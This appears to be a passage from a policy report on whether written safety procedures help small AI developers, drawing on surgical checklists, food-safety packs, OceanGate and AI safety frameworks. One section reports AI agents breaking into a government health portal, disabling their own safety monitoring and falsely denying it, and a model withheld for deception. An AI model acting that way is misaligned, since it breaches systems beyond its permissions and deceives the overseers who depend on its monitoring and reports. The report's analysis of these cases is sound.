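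## Does writing procedures down make an organisation safer?

Banks that wrote more down made better acquisitions, but bad acquisitions rarely cause deaths. Mistakes in hospitals and restaurant kitchens can be fatal, so these are a closer comparison for a developer of dangerous models. Studies of small firms provide less evidence about preventing harm, but the firms are about the size of a small AI developer.

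### Small firms that know their risks

Sakka, St-Pierre and colleagues (2025) surveyed 500 small and medium-sized Canadian manufacturers for *SMEs’ resilience in the manufacturing sector*. Firms with a risk-tolerant culture tended to be more resilient, but formal risk management was not associated with greater resilience overall. Among firms that had formalised their risk management, both the culture and the formal methods were associated with greater resilience, but only in fairly stable business environments.

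Neither result is strong evidence for or against written procedures. A cross-sectional survey, which collects its data at one point in time, can show that two things occur together but not which came first. A firm might set up formal risk management because it has just had a terrible year, which would make the procedures look ineffective. A rich firm might cope well with shocks and also have staff to spare for procedures, which would make the procedures look more effective than they are.

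The second result may mean that formal risk management helps only when it is thorough. But firms that keep up a thorough system may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain the result instead.

The survey gives even less support to informality at an AI developer. AI developers do not work in calm surroundings, and people in a risk-tolerant culture are willing to take risks, which is different from an engineer feeling able to stop a release.

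*Risk management in small family firms* (Mitter, Postlmayr and Kuttner, 2020) studied ten firms with 10 to 49 staff in depth. The owners knew about most of their specific risks and took steps to reduce them. But the vast majority had no formal risk management system and did not prepare for crises or emergencies. They relied on long-standing, trusting relationships with the people their business depended on.

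Relying on relationships can work well for ordinary trouble. A supplier who has known the owner for 20 years may wait for a late payment. But if somebody steals the 40-person company's model weights, goodwill won't get them back. Mitter and colleagues advise owners to make the most of their relationships and also to manage risk more systematically. Ten firms are too few to show how common this gap is, but Zollo and Winter's theory would predict it, since people learn to handle everyday problems by experience and get no practice with rare ones.

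### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm who the patient is and which operation they are about to do. They introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong. At the end, a nurse confirms that nobody has left a sponge or needle inside the patient.

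*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compares how patients fared before and after eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural district of Tanzania, introduced a checklist for surgery. The death rate fell by almost half.

The hospitals received much more than a written checklist. Each had a local project leader and the support of its management. Before the checklist was introduced, the researchers told each leader where that hospital was falling short. Teams adapted the checklist to their own way of working and learned it through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The researchers also visited every site. Three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics, because doses given on the wards were often delayed.

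At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist could plausibly have caused both changes.

The results from one hospital in a rich country are more puzzling. Complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though staff were already carrying out all six of the measured safety steps for 94% of patients and that figure barely changed. The briefings may have helped people work together, or staff may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but the hospitals still knew that somebody was counting their complications.

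The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, and deaths were rare enough for chance to affect the size of the fall. The second group of patients had about 32 deaths, compared with the 59 or so expected at the old death rate.

### The same idea by government order

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in a three-month period afterwards.

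| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites around the world | 101, nearly all those doing surgery in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Preparation | Local leader, feedback, training and visits | Some education at most hospitals, no compulsory team training |
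| Evidence that staff used it | Researchers measured six safety steps | Hospitals reported their own use, at 98% or more after June 2010 |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a fall close to the halving in the earlier study. If the small fall in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes' conversation before each operation.

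Gawande objected in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study by Urbach and colleagues was too small to detect a modest benefit. He led the development of the checklist, so he had a reputation to defend, but his objection was correct. Urbach and colleagues were also right that more than 200,000 operations were enough to detect an effect as large as the one the pilot hospitals reported.

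### Did anyone use it?

Many critics of the Ontario study thought staff had filled in the form without doing what it said. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who wrote that "it is not the act of ticking off a checklist that reduces complications". He thought Ontario's true rate of use was far below the reported 98%. About 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, which he took as a sign that teams had never met to adapt it.

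Other evidence makes this plausible. Gawande points out that British hospitals also reported almost universal use of the surgical checklist after a national order, but observers found staff following its critical elements in 9% of cases. *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) compared operating room video with electronic records of the same care and found a much higher completion rate in the records.

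An AI developer could easily produce the same kind of record. If the release form has a box for "filters on", a tired engineer can tick it from memory. Requiring the output of a test request that the filters should block means the engineer has to send that request.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that few of their critics had considered that the checklist might be less effective than people thought. Many of its items had been standard practice in North America for years, so there was less for it to improve. The checklist's reported benefit was also larger than the combined effect of its parts.

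They also warned that studies can overstate a checklist's benefit if they count only the operations in which staff completed it. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and the patients in those operations were much less likely to die. But staff skip checklists most often in emergencies, when patients are in more danger anyway. A developer could make the same mistake. If the 40-person company used its release checklist for routine updates but skipped it when rushing out a major new model, the releases with a checklist would have the better record even if the checklist were useless.

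Elzerie de Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of the checklist in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Of the 18 that examined deaths, four found a significant fall and one found a significant rise. None of the studies in developed countries found a significant fall. The review's two randomised trials, one in India and one in Norway, both found fewer complications of some kinds, but both had weaknesses. The Norwegian researchers, for example, left out the quarter of operations in which staff had not complied with the checklist.

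Programmes with more support have reported better results. In South Carolina, every hospital could join a programme in which staff customised the checklist, tried it on a small scale and received coaching from people who had watched them use it. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in the other 44. Hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme were probably more committed to safety already, so the coaching may not explain all of the difference.

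Scotland is a better test in one respect, because its programme covered every acute hospital. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of admissions between 2000 and 2014. Surgical deaths fell much faster while hospitals were adopting the checklist than before, and there was no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. The checklist was one part of a national safety strategy, so the study can't isolate its effect.

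The checklist probably does some good when people use it properly, and more where they had been missing basic steps. The 40-person company has never written down who can take a model offline at night, so it is more like the hospital where 70% of patients didn't get their antibiotics correctly than like a hospital in Toronto. It could gain quite a lot from a one-page checklist, but a law that made it fill one in would not ensure that anybody did the checks.

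A checklist works better when somebody has the power to enforce it. The Incidental Economist describes a programme to prevent catheter infections in 108 intensive care units in Michigan. It included a checklist, a cart with the necessary supplies and regular figures on infections. Except in emergencies, colleagues stopped any clinician who skipped a step. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. At an AI company, the equivalent would be an engineer who could stop the chief executive from launching a product because nobody had tested the filters.

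### Kitchens that needed a ready-made plan

Small food businesses have had much the same problem as small AI developers, in that the standard method of managing risk assumes more expertise than they have. In the food industry, that method is called hazard analysis and critical control points. A business works out where its food could become dangerous, sets a limit at each of those points, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks that it stays within the limit, and decides what to do if it doesn't. A food manufacturer can employ a microbiologist to do this, but the owner of a sandwich shop can't.

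Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp's *Enforced self-regulation, prescription, and conceptions of compliance within small businesses* (2005) examines how small British businesses dealt with food safety law. Owners tended to think they were complying if they had done what the inspector asked for on the last visit. They rarely looked for hazards themselves, which self-regulation depends on. Fairman and Yapp therefore doubted that self-regulation suited small firms and thought it more promising to tell them specifically what to do.

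Since 2006, European law has required most food businesses to have procedures based on hazard analysis. Britain's Food Standards Agency produced a pack for small caterers, *Safer food, better business*, in which experts have already done most of the analysis. Its sheets cover cleaning, cooking, chilling and keeping raw food away from ready-to-eat food. A cook can check a chicken by looking for pink meat or juices, without working out a safe temperature and time.

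The pack is only partly ready-made, because the sheets also include the question "How do you do this?" with a space for the answer. An owner who writes "we keep raw chicken on the bottom shelf" has had to look at the fridge. This may be a good compromise between Ontario's unmodified checklists and requiring every sandwich shop to invent its own plan. Each day, staff sign a diary to confirm the opening and closing checks, and otherwise write only when something goes wrong.

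This is good design, but it doesn't prove that the pack prevented food poisoning. The pack also relies on hazards being much the same in every kitchen and from year to year, as they are with raw chicken. Two AI models, however, can have quite different dangerous skills. A small developer could use a similar pack to learn how to control access to its model weights or whom to ring about a break-in. The pack would be much less useful for working out which new skills to test for, and somebody would have to keep rewriting it.

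### What policies do inside AI companies

Most research on written rules in AI companies concerns "responsible AI", a broad term covering fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work. Before about 2022, a developer might discover a bias by accident, or test for one only after a public scandal. In studies published since 2023, more companies have formal policies, specialist staff and regular procedures. Some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

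The staff often lack the knowledge to follow these procedures well. More than 120 of the 161 studies found gaps in expertise or training, and a similar number found that companies gave the work lower priority than building and releasing products. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A small developer could likewise run a downloaded safety benchmark without understanding it, and the result would look like evidence of safety, which could be worse than having no evidence.

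Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, and interviews were by far the most common method. The review is therefore good evidence of what people in these jobs say they do, but not of whether the new policies made any product safer.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, run training and coached people individually. Data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in only the part that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team completed its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with one project, a data scientist immediately answered that there were none.

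This was a single organisation, but it had provided much of the support that critics said was missing in Ontario, and its staff still didn't see why the procedure mattered to their own work.

Nahar and colleagues then used a language model to write short stories about surprising, severe harm that a participant's own system might cause. In one, repair-scheduling software detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift, keeps postponing its maintenance and leaves a disabled employee trapped for hours. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary examples, and thought of many more kinds. The trial could not show whether the effect lasted or changed any product. Still, it would take little effort for the tester at the 40-person company to write half a page about their model finding a password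 on a hospital's network, and to have everyone read it before they fill in the release checklist.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) offers more favourable evidence for policies. It draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in product roles about how they used generative AI. People whose company had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight responsible practices in the survey. The link was strongest for adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Only 14% of respondents had done any, but the odds of having done so were 14 times higher for those whose company had a policy.

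Comparing odds makes the difference look larger than comparing percentages does. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, odds 14 times higher would mean that about 43% of people with one did, which is nearly nine times the share. That is still a big difference, and it remains after adjusting for firm size and industry.

But the policy may not have caused the testing. A company that has decided to take safety seriously might hire testers and write a policy at the same time, and Smith and colleagues suggest something similar. The answers are also self-reported, and many respondents worked in retail, manufacturing or finance and were using AI tools, not training models.

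The interviews support the idea that a written limit helps staff object to a release. Product managers said they were upholding standards their leaders had set, not deciding what was ethical. They found it hard to delay a product on their own authority when promotions depended on shipping it. But a written policy would help them little if the chief executive ignored it.

### What stopped OpenAI?

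OpenAI had a written framework throughout 2026, and in September it made two costly decisions, citing safety. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

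Over the same period, OpenAI repeatedly disclosed misbehaviour by its AI agents. It had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

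The shelved release is the better evidence that written policy works. Frameworks are meant to stop the release of models that fail a standard, and Jain said this model had failed one. OpenAI also says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If a written rule did stop the release, it was probably fairly recent, because OpenAI's first framework did not cover scheming.

But a "standard" can be a threshold set months in advance or the opinion of several worried people in September. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that month. It had just halted its most important training, and the Australian government had just learned of the Medicare breach. In those circumstances, a company might have held the model back without any framework, and even one with an excellent framework might have released it in a quieter month. To show that the rule made the difference, OpenAI would have to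 publish the rule as it stood before the tests, along with the results. A case in which managers wanted to release a model and the rule prevented them would be even better evidence.

The September training pause looks more like a reaction to a surprise, because OpenAI did much of the writing after it decided to stop. It then ended live internet access during frontier training, introduced safety cases, and began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August, when Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The new rules may prevent a repeat, but they can't have caused the September pause.

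The 19 cases don't show that OpenAI's framework was useless either, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. OpenAI also runs far more agents than any small developer, and it published these cases. A 40-person company with no published incidents may have had none, failed to notice them, or not disclosed them.

The cases show that a large company with a written framework, specialist staff and plenty of money can still repeatedly lose control of its agents. OpenAI also took a long time either to discover the Medicare breach or to tell the government about it, and a written duty to report would have solved only the second problem.

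### When writing helps

A written procedure is most likely to make an organisation safer if the people who have it can carry it out. The cook can look for pink juices, but the practitioners using the fairness toolkit didn't understand their own measurements. For the 40-person company, "if the model scores over 50% on our hacking tasks, call this outside tester before doing anything else" is a better rule than one that requires a risk estimate nobody there knows how to make.

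People also need to practise a written procedure. American veterans' hospitals introduced the surgical checklist with a day of team training, and Gawande reports that deaths began to fall only after three months, then fell every quarter for a year. OpenAI says that it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A monthly drill would show whether the 40-person company could match that, and the first one might well expose basic problems, such as the person on call not having the right password.

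Finally, somebody has to revise the procedure. The people in Deng and colleagues' review found it difficult to keep documents up to date when models changed quickly, and a small developer has fewer people to do it. Owners using the kitchen pack are supposed to look back through the diary every four weeks for recurring problems and change the method if they find any. A developer that releases a model every 12 weeks could spend an hour after each release doing the same, with one named person responsible for crossing out whatever no longer applies.

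## Does unwritten practice survive growth, turnover and commercial pressure?

Everyone at the 40-person company knows to show a surprisingly low test score to the tester before believing it, and the company is small enough that nobody had to write the rule down. But Eisenhardt and Martin warn that growth and staff turnover make simple processes easy to forget, because these processes give people so little structure to follow. In slower markets, the main risk to a company's advantage comes from outsiders, while in fast ones its own way of working may also break down.

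Eisenhardt and Martin say that lightly structured processes take constant effort to maintain, because they keep slipping towards too much structure or too little. A start-up that is hiring every week and rushing to meet a launch date has little effort to spare.

### A team that triples

Suppose the company grows from 40 people to 120 in 18 months and loses 15% of its original members a year. About 31 of the original 40 would remain at the end (40 × 0.85^1.5), or 26% of the staff.

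Practices that people learned by working together become rarer still. A team of 40 contains 780 possible pairs of colleagues, and at the start both people in every pair know the company's habits. When the team has grown to 120, it contains 7,140 pairs, and only 465 of them, about one in 15, consist of two original members. If the company picked three people at random to handle a release, there would be a 40% chance that none were from the original team.

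Most newcomers would therefore learn the job from other newcomers. They might send low scores to the tester without knowing what she looks for, and stop sending them when she was busy. To prevent this, each of the 31 remaining members would have to teach about three new colleagues while doing their own work.

The tester has a 22% chance of leaving within 18 months. If she trains a second person to do the same work, the chance of losing both is about 5%. This assumes that they leave independently, which may not hold because a rival might hire them together.

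The company can improve these odds by putting an original member on every release team, and 31 people are more than enough to do that. But this only works if someone makes it a rule and remembers it when a launch is late and the only original member who could join the team is on holiday.

### OceanGate

OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in an experimental carbon-fibre submersible called the Titan. At one time it employed more than 30 people, about as many as the imaginary AI company. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable.

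A submersible's owner can ask a classification society, an independent body, to check the design and construction against published rules. OceanGate did this for its first submersible but not for the Titan. Rush claimed that classification societies held back innovation and that regulators were not up to his technical level.

The board also found commercial reasons. The Coast Guard certifies passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet (about 46 metres), and OceanGate was selling trips to 3,840 metres. The company called its passengers "mission specialists" to get round the passenger rules. When the Bahamas said in 2019 that it would register the Titan only if a classification society had approved it, OceanGate gave up on registering it there and never registered it anywhere else.

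Rush was partly right about the rules. The Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, and the agency had no specific inspection standards for their design or construction. The board's chair, Jason Neubauer, later called for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*. An AI developer with a new kind of model could fairly make the same complaint about an outdated list of tests, but it would still need somebody independent to examine the model.

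OceanGate had plenty of warnings. In January 2018 its director of marine operations inspected the first version of the Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. At a two-hour meeting the next day, he argued for more tests of the hull. Rush said the director's idea of the correct way to do things was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired the director four days later, then sued him after he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. More than 20 submersible professionals also signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice.

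In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot joined a test dive and heard noises like gunshots coming from one part of the hull. He asked Rush, "what are your go/no-go criteria?" In an AI safety framework, such criteria are called thresholds. Rush replied that he was planning up to five more dives to gather data and experience.

OceanGate's director of engineering stopped one year's expedition to the Titanic by refusing to approve it, because data from the hull's sensors worried him. An inspection then found a large crack. OceanGate fired the director and eventually scrapped the hull. Rush left the engineering post vacant before the 2023 season, and the board noted that this removed someone who might have blocked that expedition too.

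By then the Titan's second hull was also damaged. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as the submersible neared the surface, and its sensors recorded signs of a serious structural failure. When a contractor passed on the passengers' concerns, one of OceanGate's directors told her, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset". The company sent her home early and continued diving.

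OceanGate was also running out of money. It replaced full-time staff with contractors and volunteers, and asked employees to go without pay for a time. It left the Titan uncovered in a Canadian car park over the winter, and the hull repeatedly froze and thawed. The storage company had offered a cover for $1,750, but OceanGate reportedly didn't reply.

### A manual that nobody enforced

OceanGate had a 155-page safety manual, although it might look like a company that relied on skill instead of documents. The manual required the company to cancel a dive after three significant safety problems, or "strikes". Investigators found no case of the company doing so, and former employees didn't know how to calculate the risk score. The manual also called for a director of safety, but investigators couldn't work out who held that job. Several employees assumed it was the chief executive, Stockton Rush.

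Rush ignored other written requirements to save time. The Titan's design called for 18 bolts to hold the front dome in place, but he once used four. The dome fell off while the crew was hoisting the Titan onto a ship in 2021, though nobody was hurt.

The board concluded that OceanGate would probably have avoided the disaster if it had followed its own manual and let people speak openly. The claim about the manual is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that only four of the manual's 155 pages covered safety procedures specific to dives. A crew that followed every page might still have trusted a badly designed hull. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), from a separate federal investigation, also faults the engineering process.

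The evidence about founder control is stronger. Rush was OceanGate's chief executive, main pilot, primary investor and, in practice, safety officer. His board mostly listened to his plans. In 2015, after a test dive with a badly secured hatch, the company's own near-miss report described how Rush's authority and the presence of VIP guests had created a "get it done" mentality. OceanGate had correctly identified the problem in writing eight years before the implosion, but Rush was the person who had to act on it.

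At a small AI developer, the chief executive may decide whether to release a model, set the risk limit that would block a release, and have the power to dismiss the tester who reports that a model has exceeded that limit. If so, the tester's independence depends on the chief executive's character, whether or not the company has a formal framework.

The OceanGate case can't show how often founders behave like this. The Coast Guard investigated the company because the Titan imploded, and accident investigations leave out small companies whose founders listened to warnings, or ignored them and were lucky. A powerful founder can also cancel a dangerous project quickly. The case shows how several checks can fail together, but it isn't evidence that small companies are generally more dangerous than large ones.

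### Where are the quiet successes?

A fair comparison also needs a small organisation that did dangerous work for years with few documents and a strong safety record. Well-documented examples are hard to find. Investigators rarely study a year without accidents the way they studied the loss of the Titan submersible, which took them two years, and a company that writes little down leaves researchers little to study.

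The nearest examples come from business. Yahoo's managers made successful alliances using only two rules. Eisenhardt and Martin quote a manager at a computer company who said, "We do everything on the fly". The manager was uncomfortable with the lack of structure, but had seen more structured companies fail while this one led the market, and added, "I hesitate to mess with what is working".

That reluctance was reasonable for someone who could see how well the products sold, but it could lead a safety team to keep a bad test for years.

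Some small organisations may well have excellent unwritten safety habits. A convincing example would have kept its safety record through fast growth or its founder's departure, because until then the habits could have depended on the original members. An independent investigator would also need to have looked for near misses, since a clean record alone proves little. Until such cases turn up, nobody can say whether OceanGate is typical of small organisations under pressure or an extreme example.

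### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Companies with written commitments face commercial pressure too, and some of their frameworks reflect it. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly measured risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research non-profit GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

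Written frameworks can allow a company to loosen its safeguards if they measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose a company's framework requires strong filters on any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak filters. The company might then weaken its own filters, reasoning that criminals could use the competitor's model anyway.

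| Company | How its framework took other models into account, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
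| Meta | It counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | It looked for help beyond what existing public research and tools gave, which might include other models |

Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive. If strict safeguards on one model make the world no safer, a company may do more good by spending the money elsewhere. But the company first has to establish that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

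Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still working out whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Anthropic would know much less about a competitor's model, and outsiders cannot see some safeguards.

A developer's model can add risk even when a competitor's model is more useful to criminals. A criminal may not know that the competitor's model is more useful, or may find it difficult to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. When the danger is harmful health advice, the total harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second such model makes things worse. And if each of two models had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one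 would escape would be almost 2%.

Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of six companies in turn accepts 10% more risk than the one before, the sixth accepts 77% more than the original level (1.1⁶ = 1.77), although no company thought it was making a large change. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster process, in which one careless developer prompts all the others to lower their safeguards at once.

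A small developer could be that careless one. If the 40-person company released a highly capable model with weak safeguards, it could give much larger companies a reason to weaken theirs. The company should also be wary of copying such a clause into its own framework, because it could almost always find a competitor with weaker safeguards and has few people to check whether the comparison is fair.

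### How OpenAI changed its framework

OpenAI's first framework had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025, explaining that if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, overall risk could rise and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that a change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, share information to support its decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

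The clause weakened the commitment on paper, because it let OpenAI lower its safeguards in a situation for which the old framework made no exception. That doesn't mean OpenAI has used it. The conditions also limit how far safeguards could fall. If every company followed them, all would keep stronger safeguards than the worst developer, though possibly only slightly stronger.

Anthropic relaxed its wording earlier, in October 2024. Its 2023 policy allowed for looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Under the new wording, Anthropic needed only to find that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press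 the American government to regulate.

Not every revision goes in this direction. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept other references to what competitors do.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He also led the drafting of its current framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). In October 2026 he resigned and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. He told an American radio interviewer that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

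Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

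OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures could be useful and still leave staff as rushed as before. However, OpenAI had just shelved a model that failed its safety tests, so it was sometimes willing to miss a launch.

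Robinson's account is one person's view, published only as he was leaving. Some people online argued that anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose their stock holdings. But he had spent years writing OpenAI's safety documents and had little reason to play down their value. His criticism is good evidence that a company can have a detailed framework and still do daily work that an experienced member of its safety team considers careless.

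His resignation also shows how quickly the staff who remember a company's earlier decisions can become a minority. After three and a half years, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Most of OpenAI's staff must therefore have arrived after him. They could learn why the company had made its earlier safety decisions only from documents or from the few people who had been there.

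His criticism of a large developer is also relevant to small ones. He objected to trial and error, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable. A small team that learns by doing uses much the same method, usually with fewer people to notice when something goes wrong.

### What a written version adds

Written rules didn't stop Rush from using four bolts when the design specified 18, or OpenAI from rewriting its framework, but they made both changes possible to identify. Investigators could say exactly how far Rush had departed from the design, and Williams and colleagues could date OpenAI's new clause by comparing the two versions. If the 40-person company gradually stops consulting its tester as it grows, nobody may ever decide to drop the habit, and there may be no record that it existed.

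People can notice a change only if they can see both the old version and the new one. OceanGate's passengers heard that the Titan had made dozens of dives, but that count included 49 by its first hull, which had been scrapped. The second hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers to the Titanic. Someone reading the dive records could see the difference only if they knew to separate the dives by hull.

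The 40-person company could make changes to its rules easier to see by keeping every old version and recording who approved each change, when and why. The chief executive could still raise the limit on hacking scores from 50% to 60% a week before a release, but an engineer who joined the following month could find the change, notice the date and ask about it.

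## How outsiders can check a written framework or an unwritten practice

A hospital wants to buy the 40-person company's model to help run its computer systems. Before signing, it sends an evaluator to spend two days checking whether the company manages risk well. The company's staff can look up who raised the limit on hacking scores, or ask the tester what she thinks of the latest results. The evaluator doesn't know the staff and has to choose what to examine.

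### Plans, actions and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides an organisation's work into planning, acting and output. A regulator can tell a firm how to plan, which equipment or steps to use, or what result to achieve. Similarly, the evaluator can read the company's plans, watch what its staff do, or look at how much harm its models have caused.

Checking results works well for something like factory emissions, because an inspector can measure them without knowing how the factory runs. It works badly for chemical accidents, because no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and accidents are so unlikely that a year without one means little. A catastrophe caused by an AI model is the same kind of event, so 12 releases without one prove little.

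Requiring every firm to use the same equipment or follow the same steps works when firms are alike and their technology is stable, which isn't true of AI developers. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best remaining option is often to make firms analyse their own hazards and write their own plans. California does this by requiring the largest developers to write safety frameworks.

Inspectors then have to judge the plans, and American food regulators struggled to do so. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year. On about half of these visits, the product line the inspector had chosen wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors' plans still didn't meet the rules.

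The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant who could check whether staff followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. After that long, an AI developer's plan would describe models no longer in use.

Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that is expensive to fix and that inspectors wouldn't spot. Firms write their own plans because they know their hazards best, but the same knowledge helps them hide the worst ones.

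### Scoring the document

A company can ignore a good framework or follow a bad one, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of review. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough to contain the risk. A compliance review checks only whether the company follows its framework.

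Even a good framework that everyone follows may not prevent harm, because its safeguards may fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Researchers can test some safeguards directly, and in one test, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' defences about half the time.

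*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the written frameworks. It scores 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria are weighted by importance and grouped into four areas that count equally. Magic, for example, scored 12%, 14%, 8% and 10% in the four areas, which gives it an overall score of 11%.

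| | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
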